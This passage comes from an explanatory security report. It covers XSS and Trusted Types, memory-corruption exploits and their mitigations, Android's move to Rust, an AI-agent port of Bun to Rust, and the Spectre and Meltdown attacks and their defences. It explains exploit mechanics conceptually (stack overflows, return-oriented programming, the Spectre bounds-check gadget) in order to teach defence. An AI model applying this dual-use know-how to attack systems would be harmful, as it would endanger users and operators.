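Trusted Types use is harder to count. HTTP Archive found the same Trusted Types policy, with a reporting address linked to Android, in 12.1% of the CSP headers it collected from mobile pages, and could not explain it. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* puts Trusted Types use at roughly one in ten Chrome page loads. That figure is consistent with Helme's count of 318 sites if a few very busy sites account for most of the use. YouTube and Gmail are among the sites that enforce Trusted Types. Helme also looked only at home pages, so the count missed sites that protect just their logged-in areas.

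Helme (2026) found in *10 Years of Web Security* that protections spread quickly when a hosting or network company could switch them on for everyone, and slowly when each site had to configure its own. An outside company can't simply switch on a strict Content Security Policy (CSP), because someone has to know which scripts the site needs. Helme founded Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring, and so has an interest in finding weak policies, but the broader pattern still seems right.

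Browser support is no longer an obstacle to using Trusted Types. Chrome has supported the feature since version 83 and Safari since version 26 (Wang, 2025, *Intent to ship*). Firefox added it in version 148, and MDN's *Window* lists it as working in the latest browsers since February 2026.

### Google's record and the rankings

According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a large application at Google such as Gmail had tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year around 2014. Google then built safe templates, types, nonces and Trusted Types into its developers' frameworks. In 2024 it reported that hundreds of complex applications built on those frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the previous three years. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, had never had one.

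If "hundreds" means at least 200, that is less than one report for every 200 applications each year, compared with ten or more for a single application before. The comparison slightly overstates the frameworks' benefit because few applications are as complex as Gmail. Google's core products are a better guide to the results for older software. Adding the same protections to these existing applications cut XSS by 90% over a decade, though some of their old components are still exempt.

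All these numbers come from Google, and they count only flaws that people found. But Google pays outsiders to look for such flaws, so a lack of reports is stronger evidence that few remain than it would be at a company that doesn't. Report URI cites Google figures in which XSS fell from 30% of bounty payments in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. That share could have fallen because Google paid out more for other bugs, though Google said the remaining XSS reports all concerned properties that had not yet moved to Trusted Types. Google introduced several protections to the same applications over the same years, so we can't tell from the figures how much each one contributed.

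Outside Google, XSS still tops MITRE's 2025 list, as it did in 2024, and the list links it to seven vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. As with SQL injection, the rank is weak evidence about the average website, but it shows that new software with the flaw keeps appearing. Google could steer its own developers to its frameworks, but no one has that authority over the web, and browser makers can't remove `innerHTML` without breaking many existing pages.

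Browsers can at least offer developers a safer alternative to `innerHTML`. Mozilla says Content Security Policy never spread widely enough to protect smaller sites, because it required big changes to existing pages and continuous review by experts. In February 2026, Firefox became the first browser to ship the standard version of `setHTML`, which sanitises HTML as it inserts it. If a heading contains an image with a script attached, `setHTML` keeps the heading and removes the image. A site can also use a Trusted Types policy to block `innerHTML`. Developers still have to replace the old calls and turn the policy on.

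## What has reduced memory corruption in C and C++ software?

A browser can guard sinks like `innerHTML` because web pages have only about 60 of them, but ordinary C and C++ programs are full of operations that can corrupt memory. Any array access or pointer use can do so if its safety precondition fails. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) traces the first report of such flaws to 1972. In 1988, the Morris worm infected thousands of computers on the early internet, partly by sending an oversized request to `fingerd`, a program that gave out information about a machine's users. Memory errors still account for about 70% of the serious flaws in large C and C++ codebases, according to Rebert and Kern.

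### From a memory error to control of the program

A buffer overflow can be as simple as this:

```
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
}
```

When a program calls a function, it saves a return address, the place in the code to resume afterwards, on the stack. This area of memory also holds the function's local variables. `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches a zero byte, whatever the size of the destination. An input of 16 characters or more writes past the end of `name`, and a long enough one overwrites the return address. When `greet` finishes, the processor jumps to the address the attacker supplied. In the classic attack, that address pointed into the input, where the attacker had placed machine code to run.

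An attacker can also take control through a use-after-free. Suppose a script on a web page deletes a button while other code in the browser still has a pointer to it. The script then creates a string of the same size, and the browser puts it where the button was in memory. Many C++ objects begin with a pointer to a table of their functions. When the other code tries to redraw the button, it reads that pointer from the attacker's string and jumps to a function the attacker chose.

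An attacker can sometimes exploit memory corruption without redirecting the program. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of three decades of attacks and defences, gives the example of a variable called `isAdmin`. If an overflow changes it from false to true, the program's own code gives the attacker an administrator's powers. The survey calls this a data-only attack.

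One memory error can also lead to others. An attacker who overwrites the stored length of a string can then use a script to read memory far past the string's end.

### Exploit mitigations and how attackers got round them

Exploit mitigations leave these bugs in the program and try to block the later steps of an attack. Szekeres and colleagues compared the cost of the main ones, using figures from the developers of each tool:

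| Mitigation | General technique that defeats it | Average slowdown (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Write past the canary, or read it first | Under 1% |
| Non-executable memory | Reuse the program's own code | None |
| Address randomisation | Leak an address | None, or 10% for full coverage on 32-bit machines |
| Control-flow integrity | Use permitted jumps, or change only data | 16%, or 21% with a shadow stack |

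A stack canary is a random value between a function's local variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the program can detect the overflow by checking the canary before the function returns. But an attacker who controls an array index can skip the canary and write to the return address directly. Canaries also don't protect function pointers stored elsewhere, which use-after-free attacks usually target.

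Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running anything stored in areas meant for data, including machine code in an attacker's input. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. In return-oriented programming, they fill the stack with a series of return addresses. Each leads to a few useful instructions that end in a return, which sends the processor to the next address. The standard C library usually contains enough of these fragments for an attacker to perform any computation. Browsers also complicate this defense because they compile JavaScript as they run, so they need some memory that is both writable and executable.

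Address randomisation puts code and data in different places each time a program starts, so the attacker doesn't know where the fragments are. A single leaked address can reveal the layout. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that bypassed both randomisation and non-executable memory. Five of them targeted software that runs scripts, so the attacker's own script could read the leaked address and build the rest of the attack as it ran. Randomisation was also incomplete, because most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed address to avoid the 10% slowdown.

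Control-flow integrity (CFI) adds a check wherever the program reads the destination of a jump from memory. A tool works out in advance which destinations are legitimate, and the check rejects the rest. A precise list for each jump requires analyzing the whole program, including its libraries, so practical versions often share a single list among all jumps. Attackers can then still redirect a jump to many functions. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the return addresses so that each function can return only to its caller. Neither defense stops an attack that changes only data.

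Canaries and randomisation are probabilistic because they depend on secrets that an attacker may guess or leak. Non-executable memory and control-flow integrity (CFI) deterministically block certain actions, but attackers can exploit memory errors in other ways.

Two research tools for C, SoftBound and CETS, record the bounds of every pointer's target and whether that target is still allocated, then check both each time the pointer is used. Their developers proved that the combination catches every memory-safety violation, but it more than doubled programs' running time on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use.

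Processor makers have since moved some mitigations into hardware. Rebert and Kern say that a mitigation typically adds a few per cent of overhead and that attackers regularly bypass mitigations. They still consider a mitigation worthwhile if bypasses are much rarer than bugs, because an attacker then needs a new bypass as well as a new bug.

### How Rust prevents the errors

Rust is a programming language for the same low-level work as C and C++. Its compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, including this one:

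```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

Here `first` is a reference to the first element of `scores`, a growable array. Adding a fourth element may force the program to move the array to a bigger block of memory and free the old block, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ compiles and may pass its tests. Rust's compiler rejects the program because the code changes `scores` while a reference to its contents is still in use.

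This relies on Rust's ownership rule. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references. Rust allows either any number of references that only read the value or a single one that can change it at a time. The compiler also works out each reference's lifetime, which is the part of the program where it must stay valid, and rejects the program if the value might not last that long.

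Rust enforces its memory rules during compilation, so they don't slow the finished program. Java and Go instead use a garbage collector, which frees memory only once nothing refers to it, but this slows programs and can cause unpredictable delays. Rust's rules, however, exclude some harmless designs, such as objects that refer to each other in a loop. Programmers can handle those by counting references at run time.

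Rust also checks array indexes while the program runs, because lifetimes don't prevent buffer overflows. If an index is out of bounds, the program stops with an error. The compiler omits the check where it can prove that the index is always valid.

The compiler can't check some operations, such as following a raw pointer, controlling hardware or calling a C library. Rust allows these only in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer must ensure that their preconditions hold. Rust's own growable array depends on such a block. Kern explains that the array stores a raw pointer and a length, and follows the pointer after checking the index. This is safe as long as the pointer leads to allocated memory with room for that many elements, and every element contains a valid value. Other modules can't change the pointer or the length, so a reviewer can confirm these conditions by reading one module.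 But a mistake in that module could corrupt memory anywhere in the program, including memory that belongs to code with no `unsafe` blocks.

### Android's results

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

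The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. A news report in the Vulners database gives 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024, a drop of about 84%. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during those years, so not all of the drop can be attributed to Rust.

Vander Stoep reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

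The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unexploitable anyway. Scudo puts inaccessible guard pages around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash.

One flaw is too few to estimate a precise rate. But if the true rate were 1 per million lines, Google should have found about five by now, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 4%. Even 1 per million lines would be a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

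Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google puts the average lifetime of a vulnerability at about 2.5 years. If Rust's flaws were found at that pace and the typical line were two years old, Google would have found about 55% of them, so correcting for this would less than double the rate. Google's developers also chose which components to write in Rust, and these may differ from the C and C++ code in ways the figures don't show, which is harder to correct for. All the data comes from Google, which has promoted Rust for years.

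From these figures, `unsafe` blocks also appear less dangerous than critics feared. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside them. If those lines were as faulty as C, they alone should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that the blocks are safer than that partly because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, and partly because reviewers examine them more closely.

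### Why changing only new code works quickly

Most of Android's code is still in unsafe languages, yet its memory-safety flaws fell within a few years. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If vulnerabilities last *L* years on average, then the density of flaws in code that is *t* years old is roughly

*d*(*t*) = *d*(0) × e^(−*t*/*L*),

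where *d*(0) is the density in new code. With *L* at 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes, which bring the ratio down to 3.4.

Suppose a team introduces 100 memory-safety flaws a year and they last 2.5 years on average. The software then contains about 250 at any time. If the team writes all new code in Rust from now on, about 92 will remain after 2.5 years and about 34 after 5 years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

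A real team can't switch to memory-safe languages all at once. Google simulated a ten-year transition in a codebase that doubles in size every six years. By the end, the number of memory-safety flaws had fallen sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

Researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that someone has found, so old code may contain more flaws than the model's curve predicts if some are very hard to find. The decline also depends on people continuing to search old code and fix it.

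Rust seems to have saved Android's developers time as well. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The compared changes were similar in size and came from overlapping groups of developers, but the tasks may not have been equally difficult.

### Rewriting old code with AI agents

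If old code has fewer flaws per line, rewriting it brings less benefit than writing new code safely. Components exposed to untrusted data are an exception. Chromium, for example, has replaced its PNG, JSON and web font parsers with Rust versions. This helps it follow its Rule of 2, which limits how unsafe code may handle untrusted data.

Large-scale rewrites used to be too expensive. In March 2024, Rebert and Kern wrote that Google had hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and that rewriting it on a large scale would probably remain impractical. AI agents have since made rewriting much cheaper.

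Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Its developers kept finding use-after-free errors and memory leaks despite running a memory-error detector on every change. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model ported it to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

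The agents first wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust and a table of lifetimes for the program's data structures. For each file, one agent then wrote the translation, two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failures in Bun's test suite. The tests, which include more than a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version.

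One mistake the reviewers caught involved libuv, a C library. The new code scheduled a connection for libuv to close later, then freed the memory libuv would need to close it. The code compiled without errors because Rust can't check what a C library does with a pointer. About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, largely because Bun still relies on C and C++ libraries.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the developers have since fixed. One of the 19 exposed an indexing mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped with an error, but the old macOS and Linux versions could have written past the end of the array because Bun's developers had built them without bounds checks.

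Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch those in a million new lines. Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Bun's bugs came from too little engineering effort, not from the language. The objection about tests is strong for logic errors, and the 19 new bugs support it. It is weaker for memory errors, because the compiler checks the safe part of the code regardless of how good the tests are.

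The port is already in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. At that price, porting 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, not counting the engineers' time. A large company could afford that, but few old C++ systems have a test suite as thorough as Bun's or one that works unchanged in a new language.

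### Protecting the code that stays

Developers can make C and C++ code harder to attack without rewriting it. Bounds checks in C++'s standard containers deterministically stop some overflows. Use-after-free errors are harder to prevent because a program has no quick way to find every remaining pointer to an object it frees.

Chrome's MiraclePtr replaces ordinary pointers with ones that count the references to an object. If the program frees an object while one of these pointers still points to it, the memory isn't reused, so an attacker can't put anything else there. This protection is deterministic for the pointers it covers. Rebert and Kern say it protects against the exploitation of about half the use-after-free flaws in Chrome's main process.

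Hardened allocators change how a program allocates memory. Scudo's guard pages reliably stop overflows past the end of a large block. Apple's allocators group objects by type, so an attacker can't easily put a string in the memory of a freed button. But these allocators work in 16-kilobyte pages and can't separate small objects within the same group.

CHERI, a research processor design, turns every pointer into a capability, which includes the bounds of the memory it may reach. The processor checks those bounds each time the pointer is used, so the protection against overflows is deterministic. To prevent use-after-free, the system does not reuse freed memory until it has found and revoked the remaining pointers to it. Rebert and Kern say CHERI could make old C++ code memory-safe with few changes, but in 2024 they considered it an open question whether it would be fast enough.

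Memory tagging is already in commercial processors. The processor gives each block of memory one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in pointers to that block. If a program uses a pointer whose tag doesn't match, the processor raises an error. A block gets a new random tag when the program frees and reuses it, so an old pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of still matching, and tagging can miss a use-after-free bug. Tagging can reliably catch an overflow into the next block, because the allocator can always give neighbouring blocks different tags. Rebert and Kern estimate that tagging reliably stops 10% to 15% of memory-safety bugs.

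An attacker who learns the tags can defeat the probabilistic part. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, cites research in which attackers recovered tags on Google's Pixel phones through speculative execution. Apple's system of the same name combines tagging with its typed allocators and measures to keep the tags secret. It checks tags immediately on every access, since a delayed check would give an attacker time to act. It is always on for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 70 other processes. According to Apple, it requires an A19 or M5 processor or later, so older devices get only the software parts.

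In Apple's own tests, its attack team tried to adapt real exploits to the new system, including six complete chains of the kind that spyware companies use, and could not get any of them to work. Apple acknowledges that the system may not stop an overflow inside a single block, because the whole block has the same tag. For example, a name could overflow into an `isAdmin` variable in the same object.

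In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to defeat the system on a Mac. It uses two vulnerabilities, changes only data, and gives someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the Mac, so the exploit is a long way from breaking into a stranger's iPhone. Apple had spent five years on the system, which was meant to make such exploits far more expensive. Calif's small team found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit six days later, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

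## How are systems protected from processor flaws such as Spectre?

A program without memory errors can still leak its memory, because the processor sometimes runs instructions that the program's own checks forbid. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks from January 2018, exploit this. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that Spectre worked on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based chips in popular phones.

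### What a processor leaves in its cache

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, long enough for a processor to run many other instructions. Processors shorten the wait with caches, small fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. A cache stores data in lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long.

Speculative execution lets a processor keep working during the waits that remain. When a program reaches an `if` whose condition depends on a value that hasn't arrived, a branch predictor picks the more likely outcome, based on what happened at that `if` before. The processor saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues down the predicted path. This saves time if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong, the processor restores the registers and takes the other path. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls running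 past such branches the most important performance optimisation in these processors.

Restoring the registers doesn't undo changes to the cache, so data that the processor fetched on the wrong path stays there. A program can't list what the cache contains, but it can time a read, and a fast read means the data was already in the cache.

This is a side channel, which leaks information through a measurable effect of a computation instead of through its output. Researchers had used cache timing to attack encryption software for more than a decade before Spectre. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Spectre is here to stay* that the earlier attacks could only observe work that a program really did, so programmers could concentrate on protecting the code that handled keys. Spectre can also reach data that the program isn't using at the time.

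### A bounds check the processor runs past

Kocher and colleagues give this example:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose the code is part of the operating system's kernel and an attacker can choose `x`. The check is correct and in the right place, so by the rules of the language the program never reads outside `array1`.

The attacker first runs the code repeatedly with valid values of `x`, which trains the predictor to expect the check to pass. Next, the attacker pushes `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for instance by reading a lot of unrelated data, and then supplies an `x` far beyond the end of the array, so that `array1[x]` is a secret byte elsewhere in the kernel's memory. Suppose that byte is 75, the code for the letter K.

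While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it predicts that the check will pass, reads the 75, multiplies it by 256 and fetches element 19,200 of `array2` into the cache. The multiplication puts each possible byte value on a different cache line. When the size arrives, the processor discards this work, and `y` never receives a value. But the attacker can now time a read of `array2` at each of the 256 positions that a byte could have selected. Only the read at 19,200 is fast, so the secret byte was 75.

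An unoptimised version of the Spectre attack read about 10 KB a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. It worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the read that leaks data, so programmers can't assume the processor will run only a few instructions ahead of a check.

Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript version of the attack that read the private memory of the Chrome process running it. Chrome had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the script made its own clock by having a second thread continuously increment a counter in shared memory.

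### Why new chips could fix Meltdown but not Spectre

In 2018, operating systems normally included the kernel's memory in every program's address space, the set of memory addresses that the program's instructions can refer to. The processor was supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory. On vulnerable Intel processors, a forbidden read caused an error, but the instructions after it could use the data before the error took effect. Meltdown uses those instructions to leave a trace of the data in the cache, as in the example above.

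*Meltdown* (2018) reports reading kernel memory at up to 503 KB a second, with 0.02% of the data wrong. At that rate an attacker could copy 8 GB in about four and a half hours. The kernel's part of the address space usually included all physical memory, so the attack also exposed other programs' data. It also worked between containers, which cheap hosting companies use to run several customers' software on one kernel.

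A processor can be fast without passing forbidden data to the next instruction, so Intel corrected this flaw in later chips. Spectre is harder to remove because the victim's own code reads memory it is allowed to read, so no permission check fails. To prevent the leak entirely, a processor would have to stop predicting, or stop its wrong predictions from having any measurable effect. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) reports that processor makers did not plan to eliminate Spectre in hardware, because speculation is fundamental to how their products work.

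### Page tables, barriers and masks

Older chips needed a software defence against Meltdown. Kernel page-table isolation, which began as a research patch called KAISER, gives each program two page tables, the maps that translate its addresses into physical memory. While the program runs, the processor uses a table that leaves out almost all of the kernel. It switches to the full table when the program calls the kernel. KAISER stopped the leak in the Meltdown researchers' tests. The smaller table must still map a few kilobytes of kernel memory for the processor to work.

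The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Brendan Gregg, then a performance engineer at Netflix, expected it to be 0.1% to 6% on the company's cloud servers.

Spectre has no equivalent remedy inside a single program, so developers tried to control speculation at each dangerous point. One method is a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes later instructions wait until earlier ones have finished. Another is masking, in which the program follows a bounds check by multiplying the index by 1 if it is valid and by 0 if it isn't. The multiplication involves no branch, so the processor can't mispredict it. If the processor mispredicts the bounds check, it reads element 0 instead of a secret.

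Mcilroy and colleagues, all at Google, tried these defences in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured the effect on a benchmark called Octane:

| Defence | What it protects | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every branch | Checks of all kinds | 2.8 times |
| Masking array indexes | Array bounds checks | 10% |
| Masking after every check | Bounds checks, type checks and others | 19% |
| Retpolines | Jumps with variable destinations | 1.52 times |

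An optimising compiler may also remove masking, because the extra arithmetic has no effect when the program runs correctly. A V8 engineer once added an optimisation that unintentionally removed the Spectre protection, much as gcc deletes the overflow check in Kern's example.

Applying barriers and masks only where they seem necessary slows software less than applying them everywhere, but somebody has to find every such place. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* describes code in which the processor briefly treats an attacker's number as a pointer. The code needn't contain a bounds check, so the kernel's existing defences miss it and a programmer would have no reason to suspect it. Developers are therefore back to patching each place as it is found, and this was still going on in August 2026, when a researcher reported a better tool for finding exploitable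 code. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) lists all of the company's Zen processors as affected and refers developers to its existing guidance on software techniques.

### Eight years of repairs to the branch predictor

A second form of Spectre, usually called Spectre v2, exploits indirect jumps, whose destinations the program reads from a register or from memory. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps. An attacker's program can train the predictor so that the kernel speculatively jumps to a fragment of its own code that leaks data. This resembles return-oriented programming, except that it works even if the kernel has no bugs.

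Retpolines were the first widespread software defence. A retpoline replaces an indirect jump with a return instruction, which normally uses a separate predictor. Before the return runs, the retpoline loads that predictor with a harmless destination. Retpolines slowed V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, badly because JavaScript engines make many indirect jumps. For indirect calls in WebAssembly, a compact format for code on web pages, they added at most 2% overhead.

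*RETBLEED* (Wikner and Razavi, 2022) found that under certain conditions return instructions behave like indirect jumps and use the predictor that retpolines were meant to avoid. The fixes for Retbleed slowed systems by up to 28%, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's fix then failed against another attack, Inception, so AMD replaced it with `saferet`.

Newer processors try to keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of ordinary programs. In 2022 researchers showed with Branch History Injection that a program could still influence the kernel's predictions through the record of recent jumps. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CPUs See Less Than 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations* puts the cost of the revised defences at up to 35% on Intel processors. More attacks followed:

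| Attack | Year | Defence it got round | Fastest reported leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed | 2022 | Retpolines | 3.9 KB a second |
| Training Solo | 2025 | Separate predictions for the kernel | 17 KB a second |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Separate predictions for the kernel | 5.6 KB a second |
| VMScape | 2025 | Separation of virtual machines from their host | 32 bytes a second |
| Interrupt injection | 2026 | Cleaning the predictor before use | 5.47 bytes a second |

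*Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, does the most damage to the idea of keeping predictions separate. It shows how an attacker can get the kernel to mistrain its own branch predictions. Both the training and the misprediction happen inside the kernel, so even perfect separation from other programs wouldn't prevent the attack. The group also found two hardware flaws that broke the separation itself.

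Branch Privilege Injection exploits the short delay between a jump and the moment Intel's predictors record its result. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) shows that the attack can make the processor label an ordinary program's prediction as the kernel's on six generations of Intel chips. Their team measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% from Intel's fix, according to HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Intel says in its own *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that the effect on standard benchmarks is within the normal variation between test runs.

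VMScape matters most to cloud companies, which rent out virtual machines that share a physical computer. A customer's virtual machine could read memory belonging to the software that runs it, even in that software's default configuration. Linux Journal's *VMScape* lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake among the affected chips. The fix clears the branch predictor when control returns from the virtual machine to that software, which typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

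Intel delivered its fix for Branch Privilege Injection as microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor that carries out its more complicated instructions. Microcode can also have flaws. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* describes a bug that left some predictions in place after a command meant to erase them. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) found that microcode in some Intel designs contains branches that the processor can mispredict, causing the same kind of leak.

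The 2026 attack exploits a gap in most of these defences between cleaning the processor's predictor and using it. Trujillo and Yan observe in *TONTOU* that a processor can't do both at the same instant. With `saferet`, the gap is only two instructions long and normally lasts tens of nanoseconds. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel during the gap, and the code that handles the interrupt then spoils the predictor again. The attack succeeded in five of ten attempts on an up-to-date Linux system with an AMD Zen 2 processor, finding the file containing the administrator's scrambled password in 18 minutes.

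AMD released a patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour but told the researchers it did not consider a fix necessary, because exploiting the behaviour in practice "depends on many factors". Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow systems too much, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*.

So far, these leaks have caused more work for engineers than harm to users. PC Perspective's *All New Branch Privilege Injection For Every Intel CPU* (2025) quotes Intel as saying it knew of no real-world exploits of such flaws. An attacker must already be running code on the machine, and could often exploit a memory error more quickly. The defences may also have deterred attackers. But browsers and cloud servers routinely run strangers' code, and their makers can't assume that attackers will keep preferring other methods.

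### No safe place inside one address space

Browsers used to rely on the JavaScript language to stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data in the same process. A script could only use objects that the engine gave it, and the engine checked every access. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that Spectre ended this kind of protection.

Their argument begins with a mathematical model. Let *R* map each complete state of a processor, including its caches and predictors, to the part of that state a program is supposed to see. Many complete states map to the same visible state, because a value is the same whether or not it is in the cache. Now take two states with

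*R*(*m*₁) = *R*(*m*₂),

and suppose that some program finishes sooner from *m*₁ than from *m*₂. Anyone with a clock can tell the two states apart, so the choice between them can carry a bit of information that the visible state doesn't contain. Caches and predictors exist to produce exactly such differences in speed.

An attacker can get around a less precise clock by repeating the measurement. If a cache hit saves 100 nanoseconds, 10,000 repetitions save a millisecond. Using JavaScript and a low-resolution timer, engineers still leaked more than 10 bytes a second.

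They then built what they call a universal read gadget, a function that follows the language's rules yet can return the data stored at any address in the process's memory. They expect such a function to be possible in most languages that have a timer, on most current processors.

The engineers sketch a proof that, in their model, masking after every check stops the bounds-check form of Spectre. They found no workable software defence against variant 4, in which the processor runs a read before an earlier write to the same address has finished, so the read returns the old value. If a memory location held a number chosen by an attacker before it held a pointer, the processor may briefly use that number as the pointer. Protecting just one kind of location would have meant redesigning much of V8's compiler, and the browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection too.

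This is the judgement of engineers who had built both the attacks and the defences, not a proof that no software defence can exist. Later attacks have supported that judgement. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) lists several that run from web pages, including one that steals login tokens from web applications in Firefox.

### Delaying data that might leak

In 2019, Yu, Yan and colleagues proposed Speculative Taint Tracking to block the leaks in hardware. When a speculative instruction reads a value from memory, the processor marks that value, and anything computed from it, as tainted. It runs harmless operations on tainted values, such as addition, at full speed. It delays only instructions that could reveal a tainted value through their effects, such as a read whose address depends on it. Once the original read is no longer speculative, the processor removes the taint.

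In the earlier example, the processor could still read the 75 and multiply it by 256, but it would not fetch element 19,200 until the bounds check had passed. The check fails, so the fetch never happens and an attacker can't infer the 75 from the cache.

In simulations on standard benchmarks, the design slowed a processor by 8.5% when it treated only branch predictions as dangerous, and by 14.5% when it covered every kind of speculation. It protects only values that the processor reads speculatively, so a secret that the program had already loaded in the normal way could still leak. Relative security is a stricter standard for such designs. It requires that speculation leak nothing the program wouldn't leak when running in order. Dongol (2026) has since adapted this standard to LLM agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

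No major processor maker appears to have shipped Speculative Taint Tracking or anything equally general. AMD's August 2026 advice still relies on software to manage speculation, and researchers continue to propose alternatives, such as the finer-grained barriers in *dfence* (2026). A maker would have to sell chips that run roughly a tenth slower to stop attacks that Intel says it has not seen in use.

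### Giving each website its own process

Chrome's developers stopped trying to protect secrets inside a process that also runs an attacker's code. Instead, Site Isolation runs pages from different sites in different processes, each with its own address space. This includes a page embedded in another, such as an advertisement in a news article. A malicious advertisement may still be able to read everything in its own process, but the reader's bank details are in a different process.

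Separate processes don't protect a secret if the attacker can bring it into their own process. A page can request any address as an image. If the address leads to the bank's account data, the browser would fetch the data using the victim's login and deliver it to the attacker's process before detecting that it wasn't an image. Chrome therefore tries to recognise such responses and withhold them.

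Google turned Site Isolation on for nearly all desktop users in 2018 and reported that it increased Chrome's memory use by about 10% to 13%. Phones have less memory to spare, so on Android Google at first isolated only sites where users log in with a password, which increased memory use by about 3% to 5%. Browsers will need the extra memory as long as processors speculate in this way, but Chrome's developers don't have to find every piece of code that could leak, because the defence doesn't depend on how the attacker's script reads its own process. Page-table isolation protects the kernel from Meltdown on the same principle.

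Process isolation doesn't protect pages from others in the same process. Chrome normally treats all the subdomains of a site as one site, so two people's pages on the same university's domain might share a process. In 2021 researchers used an attack called Spook.js to steal data across such pages. Images and scripts from other sites also still enter a page's process, because the web depends on them.

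Site Isolation also makes the browser depend on the kernel and the processor to keep processes separate. Processes on one machine can share a branch predictor, so an attack like the one grsecurity describes can cross between them. An attack on the kernel can expose every process. Chrome's users therefore still need the branch predictor fixes, even though a new bypass of one fix no longer gives every web page an easy way to read other pages' data.

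Some services run code from too many customers to give each one a separate process. Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for a large number of customers and puts many of them in the same process to save memory. Cloudflare watches for suspicious behaviour and moves the programs responsible into their own processes. The Hacker News reports that researchers found this insufficient in production. Cloudflare then improved the detection and added memory protection keys, a processor feature that can restrict access to parts of a process's memory. Cloudflare said it had found no sign of anyone exploiting the weakness in the previous three years.

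## Can AI bug-finding make patching sufficient?

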